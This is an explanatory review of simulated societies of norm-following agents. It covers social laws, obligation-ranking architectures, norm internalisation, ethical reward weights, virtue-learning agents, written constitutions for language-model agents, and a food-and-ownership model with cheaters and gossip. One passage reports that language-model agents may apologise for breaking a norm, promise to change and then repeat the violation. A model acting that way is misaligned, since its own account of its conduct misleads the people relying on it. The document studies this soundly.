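# Artificial societies of norm-following agents: do built-in ethical rules produce cooperation?

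## Norms, social dilemmas and artificial societies

An artificial society is a computer simulation in which many agents share one world and affect one another. An agent is a program that perceives the simulated world and chooses its own actions in it. The world can be very simple, such as the 10-by-10 grid with 50 agents and 25 items of food in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002). In that simulation, walking and fighting use energy, eating restores it, and an agent with no energy left dies. The experimenter writes the rules for the agents and the grid, runs the program, and measures what the population as a whole does. Researchers are mostly interested in emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from interaction and that nobody wrote into any one agent.

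Researchers build artificial societies for two purposes. Some want to explain human societies, for instance why people respect each other's property when taking it would benefit them. Joshua Epstein, co-author of the 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, saw the simulations as laboratories for "growing" social structures from local rules (quoted on the University of Leeds course page *What Is Simulation?*). Others want to test designs for machine societies, such as fleets of robots or software agents that belong to different owners and must interact without conflict.

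A result obtained for one purpose may not serve the other. A simulation can show that certain local rules are enough to produce a pattern, but people may produce the same pattern in some other way. Hales warned readers that nobody had checked his model's assumptions against any real society. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, would likewise use recent simulations built on language models to generate hypotheses and to try out interventions before a field experiment, but never in place of one. Findings about people may also fail to hold for machines. A person who breaks a rule risks hunger, pain or disgrace, but a language model needs no food, as Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, and whatever it acts as if it cares about comes from its instructions or its training.

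### What counts as a norm

A norm is a rule about what members of a group ought or ought not to do. A designed norm is one the experimenter puts into the agents or their world before the run starts. Hales observed in 2002, however, that the field had no generally accepted definition of a norm. Researchers still use the word for at least three things: a limit on the actions available to an agent, a habit that a population settles into, and an obligation that an agent knows about and can break.

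A social law limits the actions agents may take. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined mobile robots that travel along marked paths, each with its own programmer. If every robot keeps to the right, none will meet another head-on, and the robots need neither a traffic controller nor a negotiation at each encounter. Each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and in return can count on how the other robots will behave.

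Designers of a law must decide how much freedom to leave the agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this problem for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first traffic law dictates every move, making all robots snake through the whole grid in the same fixed order. No two ever collide, but a robot may have to pass through nearly all *n*² squares to reach one close by. Their second law assumes that a robot can see one square around itself. It lays a coarser network of one-way lanes over the grid, with first-come priority at the junctions, so robots can take close to the shortest route. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically, from a description of what the agents can do and what goals they may have, is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

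*On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), by the same two researchers, formally defines a social law as a restriction on the set of actions available to the agents, so agents cannot violate it. Making a forbidden action impossible, rather than punishing it afterwards, is called regimentation.

A convention usually means a behaviour that a population settles into by repetition, though Shoham and Tennenholtz also use the word for any social law that leaves only one permitted action. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a dropped telephone call, where one person should ring back and the other should wait. It hardly matters who does which, as long as both expect the same. Shoham and Tennenholtz modelled such cases as a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn 1 apiece if they match and −1 apiece if they do not. Agents meet at random, remember what each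 action has earned them, and choose the one with the highest total. For a certain class of games, Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this rule eventually brings the whole population to a single convention. An agent that then deviates alone lowers its own payoff, so the convention needs no enforcement. Researchers differ on how much of the population must follow a norm before it counts as having "emerged", and Anagnou and Salge report thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent.

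Obligations differ in that an agent can have a reason to break them. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints, which some agents will violate, so the system has to deal with violations. Somebody must watch for them, and somebody must impose a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a norm. From here on, a norm is something an agent can break, unless the text says otherwise.

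Regular behaviour alone does not make an obligation. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same pool, they do so because there is no other water. The cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed a dividing line in *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms*: a regularity turns into a norm when, and for as long as, members of the community believe that it is prescribed. No legislator needs to have issued it. On this account norms spread partly through imitation and partly through the spread of beliefs about what one is supposed to do. (Other researchers prefer tests that look only at behaviour.)

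Conte and Castelfranchi also distinguished norm-abiding from norm-governed behaviour, as Saam and Harrer (1999) explain in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. Norm-abiding behaviour merely corresponds to a norm, while norm-governed behaviour results from an agent processing a norm, which it must represent in some form. For example, two agents might both walk past a neighbour's food. The first has no instruction for attacking an owner. The second holds the rule "do not take what another agent owns", recognises that it applies, and decides to comply. An observer could not tell them apart from this encounter alone, but they could differ when circumstances change. The second agent might extend the rule to tools, learn a new rule during the run, or decide that it is too hungry to comply.

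Conte and Castelfranchi expected norm-governed agents to do better, because they would avoid the useless or self-destructive acts that come from rigidly following a routine, and would be less prone to copy each other's errors. They conceded in 1995 that they were far from being able to test this. Saam and Harrer judged the agents that Castelfranchi, Conte and Mario Paolucci published in 1998 to be the most advanced then implemented, but still classified them as norm-abiding rather than norm-governed, with the norm built in as a constraint. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and chooses what it does. Such an agent looks much closer to the norm-governed kind because it can read a rule, quote it and argue about it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Anagnou and Salge caution that the agent may apologise for a violation,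 promise to change, and then do the same thing again.

The field that studies these matters, normative multi-agent systems, combines work on societies of autonomous programs with ideas from sociology, law and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It held an international symposium under that name in April 2005. Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one that lets agents decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms and specifies how far they may change them. Researchers study where norms come from, how an agent weighs an obligation against its own desires, and who enforces a norm. For most of the field's history, they had to translate each norm into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents language models' ability to take norms in ordinary language as their main advantage. It describes a norm-capable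 agent as one that can identify the relevant norm, detect a violation, and decide whether to comply in view of the consequences.

### Social dilemmas

Keeping to the right is an easy norm to follow because no robot gains from a head-on collision. Norms are harder to follow in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

The smallest example is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version, two agents that cooperate get 1 each, and two that defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 3. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does (3 beats 1, and −2 beats −3), so two self-interested agents end up at −2 each when they could have had 1. A social law that forbids defection solves this by raising the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from −2 (by defecting) to 1. But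 this solution assumes a central authority that guarantees compliance, so it leaves open what happens when agents can still choose to defect.

With more than two agents, the standard model is the public goods game. Six agents receive 10 tokens each. Every agent decides how many to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they contributed. An agent that puts in *c* tokens therefore finishes with

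10 − *c* + (1.5 × total contributions) / 6.

If all six agents contribute everything, the pool of 60 tokens grows to 90 and each agent gets 15. If one agent keeps its tokens, the pool of 50 grows to 75 and each agent gets 12.5. The five contributors finish with 12.5 each, while the sixth also has the 10 tokens it kept, for a total of 22.5. An agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share is called a free-rider.

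| Agents contributing all 10 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – | 90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 60 |

Each token in the pool returns only a quarter of a token to its contributor (1.5 divided by 6), so an agent that switches from contributing to keeping everything gains 7.5 tokens, however many others contribute. Each such switch loses the group 5 tokens. This conflict between individual and group interest arises for any multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than the number of agents. When only four agents contribute, each of them earns 10 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed. With fewer than four, the agents that follow the norm "contribute your tokens" are worse off than they would be in a society with no norm. A sanction of more than 7.5 tokens on every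 free-rider would make contributing more profitable than free-riding, provided that somebody is willing to pay to impose it.

In a common-pool resource problem, agents take from a shared stock instead of giving to one. For example, six agents fish every month in a lake that starts with 120 fish, the most it can hold. The fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 a month, they catch 60 in total, the remaining 60 double to 120, and they can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

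If one agent takes 20 fish and the others stay at 10, the monthly catch is 70. After the first month 50 fish remain and grow to 100. After the second month 30 remain and grow to 60. In the third month the six agents try to take 70 fish from a lake that holds 60, which empties it permanently. By then the greedy agent has caught at most 60 fish, which it could have caught in six months of restraint with a full lake at the end. Overfishing therefore leaves even the greedy agent worse off in the long run, as long as the others would have held back. If it expects them to overfish anyway, it does better to take what it can now. Agents in this game need some foresight as well as some restraint, and because a lack of either can empty the lake, an empty lake doesn't show which was missing.

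### Three generations of agents

From the early 1990s, researchers wrote fixed rules by hand for the agents in these experiments, both in small models of food and theft and in larger worlds such as Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape of 1996. From about 2017, many turned to reinforcement learners, programs that start with no strategy and adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, although Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents of 1997 already learned from payoffs in a simple way. Researchers began using language models in 2023. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) and *The Energy Society* (2026) both treat Generative Agents, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues published that year, as an early landmark. Its agents record their experiences in ordinary language, retrieve the relevant entries, draw general conclusions from them and plan their next actions.

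With each new kind of agent, it has become harder to tell where a behaviour came from. Experimenters can read a hand-written rule, but the behaviour of language-model agents derives from a vast store of trained knowledge that nobody can easily inspect, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. That store includes countless descriptions of people who cooperate, punish cheats and pay their taxes. When up to a thousand agents in the game Minecraft took up trades and followed tax rules, van Duijn and colleagues warned that the models might have been retrieving these patterns from their training data. The same doubt applies to any norm that seems to arise by itself among language models. It matters less for the hand-coded agents of the 1990s, which were not trained on text.

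Across all three generations, experiments with designed norms examine whether a norm helps when every agent follows it, whether it survives cheaters that break it when they gain by doing so, and whether it survives once agents can imitate, learn, or leave offspring in proportion to their success. The public goods game illustrates each question in a simple form. The norm helps when every agent follows it, since each earns 15 tokens if all contribute and 10 if all are selfish. However, a single cheater among contributors earns 22.5 tokens, while the contributors earn 12.5. If just one contributor copies the highest earner after each round, all six agents are back at 10 tokens within five more rounds.

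## Ways of building a norm into an agent

How an agent reacts to a free-rider's higher earnings depends on how the experimenter built the norm into it. An agent that has no option to keep its tokens will contribute no matter what its neighbours earn, but one that contributes for a bonus will stop as soon as keeping the tokens pays more than the bonus. Experimenters have mainly used five methods: removing the forbidden action, giving the agent an obligation to weigh against its desires, adding a moral term to a learner's reward, letting the agent develop character traits, and writing the rule in ordinary language for a language model to interpret.

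### Removing the forbidden action

In the social laws that Shoham and Tennenholtz first presented in 1992, an agent is always in some state and chooses one action at a time. A constraint pairs an action with a condition, such as "turn left" with "a robot is coming the other way", and forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. Programmers may give their agents any plan that never picks a forbidden action. The agents do no moral reasoning during the run because the designer has already done it.

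A law against all movement would prevent collisions too, so designers need a test of whether a law is useful. They name a set of focal states, the situations agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan for reaching any other that works whatever the other agents legally do. Tightening the law makes the others more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. The second traffic law, with its one-way lanes, does fairly well on both counts. On an *n*-by-*n* grid with few robots for its size, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes about *t* + 2*n*. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes roughly three times as long, though on long trips the robot uses hardly any extra energy.

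Finding a useful law is NP-complete because whether an action works can depend on what the law forbids everyone else to do. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by turning a well-known logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause on a list, such as "x or y or not-z", holds. In the matching search for a law, an agent has to pass through a chain of states, one for each clause. To get past the example clause, it can take the action "x", "y" or "not-z", but "x" works only if the law forbids "not-x", and likewise for the others. Choosing what to forbid then amounts to solving the puzzle. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion combinations to choose from.

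Finding a useful law becomes much easier if the agent's state splits into separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. A computer can then do it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. A slow search may also be acceptable, since designers need to run it only once, before the agents start.

The weakness of this method is that every agent has to be built to obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed this and left open how much damage a few rogue agents might do. A designer who controls the world can instead block forbidden actions at run time, but when agents belong to different owners, one of the owners may leave the constraint out. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for laws that no agent has a reason to break. He assumed cautious agents, which judge an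 action by the worst payoff it could bring. Under a stable law, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do, as long as the other agent obeys.

With the payoffs given earlier, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable law that guarantees both agents at least 1. The only law with that guarantee forbids both to defect, and if one agent obeys it, the other is certain of 3 by defecting. Tennenholtz proved that some games have no stable law, and that finding one is computationally intractable in general. He also found that a law permitting agents several actions can be stable even in games where no law prescribing a single pair of actions is stable. In social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma, a law still needs outside enforcement or agents that care about more than their payoff.

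### Weighing an obligation against desires

An agent can also hold the norm as one consideration among several. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) built agents from four lists of if-then rules, one each for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. An office worker, for example, might have an obligation not to smoke in non-smoking areas, a desire to smoke in the office, and a belief that the office is a non-smoking area.

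The agent starts from its observations and applies its belief rules until no more of them apply. Then it takes one rule from the component that comes next in its order of priority, adds the conclusion to its working set, and applies its belief rules again. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something already in the set, so a rule applied early blocks later ones that conflict with it. When no rules remain, a planner turns the result into actions. The office worker will smoke if desires come before obligations, and won't otherwise.

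The order in which an agent ranks its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires serves as its personality. These four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues kept only the six in which beliefs come first, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaged in wishful thinking. They call agents selfish if desires outrank obligations and social if obligations outrank desires. A social agent can still break a norm if its earlier intentions outrank its obligations. For example, if it has already planned to go to a conference, it may go even though it ought to visit its mother-in-law that weekend.

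Keeping the components separate prevents some odd inferences. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, give the example of someone who wants to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, but doesn't want the pain.

Some conflicts need more than a ranking. Suppose Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must warn Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would ruin Al's reputation. If Al compares only the two promises, he overlooks the duty to warn, because it arises only once he has decided against Bob's task. For such cases, the full version of the architecture works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one.

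The method gives the experimenter a norm that the agent can break and a record of why it did so. However, a ranking does not measure how strong an obligation or desire is. If obligations always outrank desires, an agent close to starving treats its hunger the same as a passing wish for a snack. Broersen and colleagues also allow partial orders, with no general preference between obligations and desires, but then the designer needs some other way to settle each conflict. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) later developed the architecture in *BOID** to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks its goals.

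### When compliance becomes a habit

People follow some norms without deliberating, which saves time. *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that first calculate whether complying benefits them and may later comply without calculating. The paper defines internalisation as coming to follow a norm as an end in itself, rather than to gain rewards or avoid punishment.

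Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for the salience of a norm, meaning how important and active the norm seems in its neighbourhood. The score rises when the agent or its neighbours comply and falls when violations go unpunished. A fine that comes with a message about the broken norm counts three times as much as a fine alone (0.99 against 0.33). An agent internalises the norm once salience reaches 1 and its calculation has given the same answer ten times in a row. If salience later drops to 0 and a rival norm scores higher, the agent goes back to calculating.

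Villatoro and colleagues tested these agents in a simulated market for web services. Fifty agents ask each other for services, and an agent that shares one is too busy to pursue its own needs for a while. A selfish agent will therefore ask for services and never provide any. Two norms compete: "always share when asked" and "share only if you can still provide high quality". The comparison agents were utility calculators, which learn from experience how rewarding each action is. They choose the best action three quarters of the time and act randomly otherwise. The researchers varied the mix from no internalisers to all internalisers in steps of ten agents, and averaged 25 runs of 20,000 time steps each.

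Successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. The internalisers adopted "always share" when providers could serve unlimited customers, then switched to the norm about quality when capacity suddenly dropped to three customers per service.

The experiment is weaker evidence for internalisation than it looks, because the two groups differed in other ways. The internalisers knew both norms from the start and ignored what they would lose by punishing a violator. The calculators had no concept of a norm and never punished anyone, since punishing would have left them worse off. The extra cooperation could therefore have come from the punishment. A better comparison group would have known the norms and punished just as readily, but still calculated whether to follow them. Villatoro and colleagues also concede that they did not show that internalisation saves computing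 time, which was one of the reasons for expecting agents to internalise norms.

These agents never recognise a society's norms if none of them knows the norms at the start, but it is enough for 10 per cent to know them. Agents can also lose a norm by watching others. An agent may break an internalised norm to meet an urgent request, much as a driver with a green light gives way to an ambulance. Agents who see this register an unpunished violation, so frequent emergencies weaken the norm until agents go back to calculating whether to comply.

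### A moral term in the reward

Reinforcement learners have no list of obligations. What they learn is a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do in each situation. An experimenter can build in a norm by changing the reward:

total reward = task reward + *w* × ethical reward

The ethical reward is negative when the agent breaks the norm and may be positive when it does something praiseworthy. The weight *w* sets how much the ethical reward counts relative to the task reward. In the public goods game, free-riding earns an agent an extra 7.5 tokens. If the ethical reward for free-riding is −1, the agent does better by contributing whenever *w* is above 7.5. With a weight of 7, it will learn to free-ride, as it would with no ethical reward.

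Few problems are this simple, because an agent usually takes many steps and the norm may affect all of them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives a method for finding a sufficient weight. In the paper's example, an agent on its way to a goal finds garbage blocking its path. It gets a reward of 20 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and +10 for pushing it into a bin.

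Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight. Throwing the garbage at the other agent is fastest and is worth 4.67 in task reward, but −10 in ethical reward. Sparing the other agent without using the bin is worth 2.27 and 0. Taking the garbage to the bin is slowest and is worth 0.59 in task reward and 2.4 in ethical reward (less than 10, because later rewards count for less). The totals are therefore:

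| Policy | Total reward | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 − 10*w* | 4.67 | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Spare the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Take garbage to the bin | 0.59 + 2.4*w* | 0.59 | 1.79 | 2.99 |

The agent stops throwing garbage at a weight of 0.24, but it uses the bin only when the weight is above 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a simple learner with a weight above 0.7, and it learned to use the bin.

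They call this procedure ethical embedding, and they proved that a sufficient weight always exists if at least one policy is fully ethical, meaning that no other policy scores better on either norm-following or praiseworthy acts. As the weight rises, the total reward of any policy that falls short of this standard drops relative to that of the ethical policy, until it is strictly worse. Only finitely many fixed policies have to be ruled out, so there is a largest weight that any of them requires. Above that weight, the agent gets the highest total reward by behaving ethically, and among the ethical policies it picks the one that is best for its own task.

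The guarantee depends on the designer having already written an ethical reward that captures the norm, a problem Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave aside. It also depends on the world having a finite number of states and actions, and on the learner finding the optimal policy, which is far from certain in a large world. Their proof covers only one learner. The other agent in the garbage game follows a fixed script, whereas in a society the others learn too, possibly with different moral rewards. The same group has since extended the method to several learners.

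A weight that works in one world can fail in another. If the designer of the garbage game multiplied all the task rewards by ten, the weight needed would rise from 0.7 to 7. An agent with a weight of 1 would then go back to throwing garbage, which would earn it a total of 36.7, against 8.3 for using the bin, even though its moral reward had not changed. Mayoral-Macau, in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, describes ethical embedding as a way of designing the environment rather than the agent. That description is fair, because the agent is still maximising reward and the designer has arranged for the ethical policy to earn the most.

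An older idea is to give learners a dislike of unequal outcomes instead of a rule. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people subtract from their own payoff α times the average amount by which others are ahead of them and β times the average amount by which they are ahead of others. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added both terms to the rewards of reinforcement learners. Agents that disliked being ahead helped to solve a public goods problem in which somebody had to clean a river so that apples would grow. Those that disliked being behind helped to protect an orchard from overharvesting by fining agents that took too much.

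In the token game, a lone free-rider gets 22.5 and is 10 ahead of everyone else. Contributing would give it 15, which is better if 22.5 − 10β is less than 15, or β is above 0.75. But if nobody contributes, everyone has 10 tokens and there is no inequality. An agent that started contributing would drop to 2.5 tokens and fall behind the others. Inequity aversion can thus sustain cooperation, but it gives no one a reason to start. A large enough penalty for keeping one's tokens works whatever the others do.

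### Learned dispositions

Virtue ethics judges people by their character more than by rules or consequences. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) builds this idea into agents with three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each a number between −1 and +1. Agents share food if their generosity is above 0 and tell others where food is if their honesty is above 0. When another agent is drowning, an agent compares its courage with the strength of the current. An agent with a courage of 0 attempts a rescue only if it has a better than even chance of success, while an agent with a courage of +1 jumps in even when both are certain to drown.

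The agents live on a central island and must cross bridges to find food on one of four other islands. On each outward crossing they have a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water, where they drown unless another agent rescues them. They can also starve. After each decision to help or refuse, an agent checks whether the result was good by its own standard and adjusts the virtue involved. Stenseke compared several standards. Selfish agents count only their own safety and food, others seek praise and avoid blame, and a third group combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents can also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same standard.

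He ran each version ten times with 100 agents for 1,000 cycles. The mean death rates, on a common scale, were:

| What the agents learn from | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish standard | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless aims combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Learning from praise and blame was only slightly better than not learning. The agents praised every rescue and every gift of food, so they trained each other to drown in hopeless rescues and to give away food they needed. Agents without learning did not become so reckless, because the most self-sacrificing agents died more often and the simulation replaced the dead mostly with offspring of randomly chosen agents. In one run without learning, average courage had fallen to −0.45 by the end. The best results came from agents that gave some weight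 to their own survival.

Dispositions are meant to carry over from one situation to the next, so that the designer needn't write a rule for each. This simulation barely tests that, because each virtue governs one kind of request and no two virtues ever conflict. The designer still has to supply a standard for the agents to learn from, which raises the same problem as writing an ethical reward. And as Stenseke points out, the death rate is visible only to somebody who can see the whole society. An agent surrounded by praise can't tell that generosity is causing deaths in its community.

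### Rules in ordinary language

Experimenters can give language-model agents a norm by writing it down. A constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that every agent in a society receives, usually as part of the prompt. The model processes these rules again at each turn. It has no separate record of its obligations, or of the rules' priorities or relative weights, that the experimenter could look up.

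The agent therefore has to interpret the rule every time. To follow "do not take what another agent owns", it must decide whether an agent still owns food it left behind three days ago, and whether taking includes borrowing. The designer of a social law has to settle these questions in advance by stating exactly when the action is forbidden. A language model can handle cases that nobody thought of, but it may handle the same case differently when the description changes slightly or when a long history of events follows the rule. So designers have to run the society to find out how well a constitution will work.

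A developer can also train the norm into the model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and the developer trains it on the improved answers. In a further stage, a model judges pairs of answers by such principles, and its judgements supply the reward. The norms learned in training remain even when the prompt contains no rules. Designers of artificial societies usually take a finished model from a company, so a society given no constitution is a poor stand-in for one without norms.

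### A hungry agent next to somebody else's food

Suppose a designer wants an agent to respect property, and the agent finds food that another agent owns. In one case, it is hungry but can reach unowned food by walking further. In the other, it will starve unless it eats now.

| How the norm is built in | Hungry, with other food nearby | Starving, with no other food |
|---|---|---|
| Action removed | Walks on | Starves |
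| Obligation ranked above desires | Walks on | Starves |
| Penalty in the reward | Walks on if the penalty is large enough | Eats, unless the penalty outweighs death |
| Learned disposition | Depends on past feedback | Depends on past feedback |
| Rule in the prompt or trained character | Probably walks on or asks the owner | Depends on how it reads the rule |

The designer of a social law could discover the starvation before running the simulation. If "starving" and "fed" are both focal states, a law that gives agents no way to get from one to the other fails the test of usefulness, and the designer has to add an exception. A ranking of obligations above desires has no such test. An internaliser might eat if its designer had listed starvation as an emergency, but its neighbours would then give the property norm slightly less weight.

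When the reward includes a moral term, whether the agent steals food depends on the size of each reward and penalty. For example, the food might add 5 to the reward, starving might subtract 20, and the ethical reward for theft might be −1 with a weight of 10. Stealing then yields −5, so the agent doesn't steal if it can find food elsewhere. If it would otherwise starve, it steals, because −5 is better than −20. Many people would approve of both choices. Ethical embedding, however, treats every theft as a failure, so it would raise the weight above 25, and the agent would starve rather than steal. Designers who want an exception for starving agents have to write it into the ethical reward.

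Stenseke's agents have no virtue that covers property. A designer could add one and let the agent weigh it against its hunger, but the virtue's value would depend on what others had praised. If they praised every sacrifice, the agent might learn to starve rather than take someone else's food. A language-model agent could also do something that isn't in the table, such as offering to work for the food or taking half and leaving a note. An experimenter would have to run the scene many times and vary the wording to learn what such an agent usually does.

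## Norm-followers among cheats, and what reputation changes

In 1995 Conte and Castelfranchi built a small society around the same situation, a hungry agent next to another agent's food. Their "finders keepers" norm forbade attacking an agent while it was eating its own food. They and other researchers tested this norm in societies where every agent followed it, then in societies where half the agents cheated, and finally with norm-followers that could remember cheaters and gossip about them.

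### The food and ownership model

The world is the 10-by-10 grid with 50 agents and 25 items of food that Hales later reused. Its opposite edges join up. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy, and can see one square in each of four directions and smell food two squares away. An agent that reaches food has to pick it up and prepare it before eating, and its neighbours can attack in the meantime. When it finishes eating, a new item appears on a random square, so a society takes in more energy the faster its agents finish their meals.

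| Action | Change in energy |
|---|---|
| Eat | +20 |
| Move one square | −1 |
| Attack a neighbour | −4 |
| Suffer an attack | −4 |
| Pick up food, prepare food, or wait | 0 |

Agents eat if they can, and otherwise walk towards any free food they see or smell. They consider an attack only when there is none. An attacker takes the food if it has more energy than its victim. It then has to pick up and prepare the item again, and a third agent may attack it while it does so. Hales notes that several agents can keep snatching an item from each other without any of them eating it.

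When an item appears, the program marks it as the property of the nearest agents, up to five of them in the original version. Each agent has one of three attack rules:

- **Blind:** attack any neighbour that is holding food.
- **Strategic:** attack only if the neighbour is not stronger.
- **Normative:** never attack an agent that is eating food it owns. (In Hales's version, the neighbour must also not be stronger.)

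These rules stay fixed for the whole run, so a norm-follower cannot start cheating. The cheaters are the strategic agents, which take owned food whenever they are strong enough.

### The same norm in uniform and mixed societies

Conte and Castelfranchi ran each society 100 times for 2,000 rounds. They recorded the agents' average energy at the end (which they called strength), the standard deviation between agents as a measure of inequality, and the number of attacks.

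| All agents are | Strength | Inequality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

(Hales describes strength as the total for the whole population. But 50 agents with a total of 4,287 units could not differ by a standard deviation of 1,443, so the figures must be averages, as Saam and Harrer describe them.)

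Norm-followers did best on all three measures. Each attack uses up 8 units of strength between the two agents and delays a meal, so a society with fewer attacks eats more and wastes less. Strategic agents waste less than blind ones but are more unequal, because hardly anyone attacks the strong. Saam and Harrer and later Hales rebuilt the model with agents that act one after another instead of simultaneously. Their figures differ, with average strengths of 7,405 and 4,451 for all-normative societies, but the three rules rank in the same order.

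The finding about inequality is less general. Saam and Harrer let pairs of neighbouring agents pool their energy, die, and leave it to two children. When the children inherited equal shares, norm-followers were still the most equal society. When one child got 90 per cent, they became the most unequal, with a standard deviation of 11,392 against 7,662 among blind agents. The norm protects whatever an agent holds, including its inheritance, while blind attacks probably take some of it away. Average strength and the number of attacks hardly changed, so the norm still worked as intended in those respects.

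The results change when two kinds of agent share the grid in equal numbers:

| Society | Strength of each half |
|---|---|
| Strategic and blind | 4,890 and 4,142 |
| Blind and normative | 5,221 and 4,124 |
| Strategic and normative | 5,897 and 2,634 |

In a uniform society, a norm-follower gives up some chances to steal and in return can eat its own food in peace. In a mixed society it gives up the same chances, but only the other norm-followers refrain from stealing from it. Cheaters get this protection from half their neighbours without giving anything up. As Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) argue in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, only norm-followers make sacrifices for the norm, while others share the benefit.

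The gap probably also widens by itself. Strategic agents attack only agents no stronger than themselves, so norm-followers become easier targets as they fall behind. That would explain why norm-followers do so much better among blind agents, which waste energy on attacks they cannot win.

In this model, a cheater in the half-and-half society ends up with more strength (5,897) than a norm-follower in a society where everyone complies (5,585). But the half-and-half society's average strength is about 4,270, which is lower than the 4,727 in a society of only strategic agents, where no one follows the norm.

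### Remembering cheaters and gossiping about them

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci then gave each norm-follower a list of all the other agents, with every agent initially listed as respecting the norm. If another agent attacks a norm-follower while it is eating its own food, the norm-follower marks the attacker as a cheater and from then on treats that agent as a strategic agent would. In another version, neighbouring norm-followers also pool their lists, ignoring any agent they have already marked as a cheater. Hales repeated both experiments.

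| What norm-followers know | Original: cheaters | Original: norm-followers | Hales: cheaters | Hales: norm-followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| Their own experience | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Their own experience and gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

Private memory raised the norm-followers' strength by 1,130 units in the original experiment but by only 70 in Hales's version. In both, the cheaters stayed more than 2,000 units ahead, because each norm-follower learns about a cheater only by being attacked by it. With 25 of each, it takes at least 625 attacks before every norm-follower knows all the cheaters. With gossip, 25 attacks could be enough, one by each cheater, provided the news reaches everyone.

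Gossip nearly closed the gap in the original experiment, but norm-followers still finished behind on average. The remaining difference of 234 units is smaller than the typical variation from one run to the next (about 300), so they probably came out ahead in some runs.

Gossip also did not make the society richer. Averaged over both halves, strength was 4,869 with private memory and 4,851 with gossip in the original, and about 4,100 in both cases in Hales's version. Gossip moved roughly 1,000 units per agent from cheaters to norm-followers. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, therefore interpret gossip as a way of redistributing the burden of the norm.

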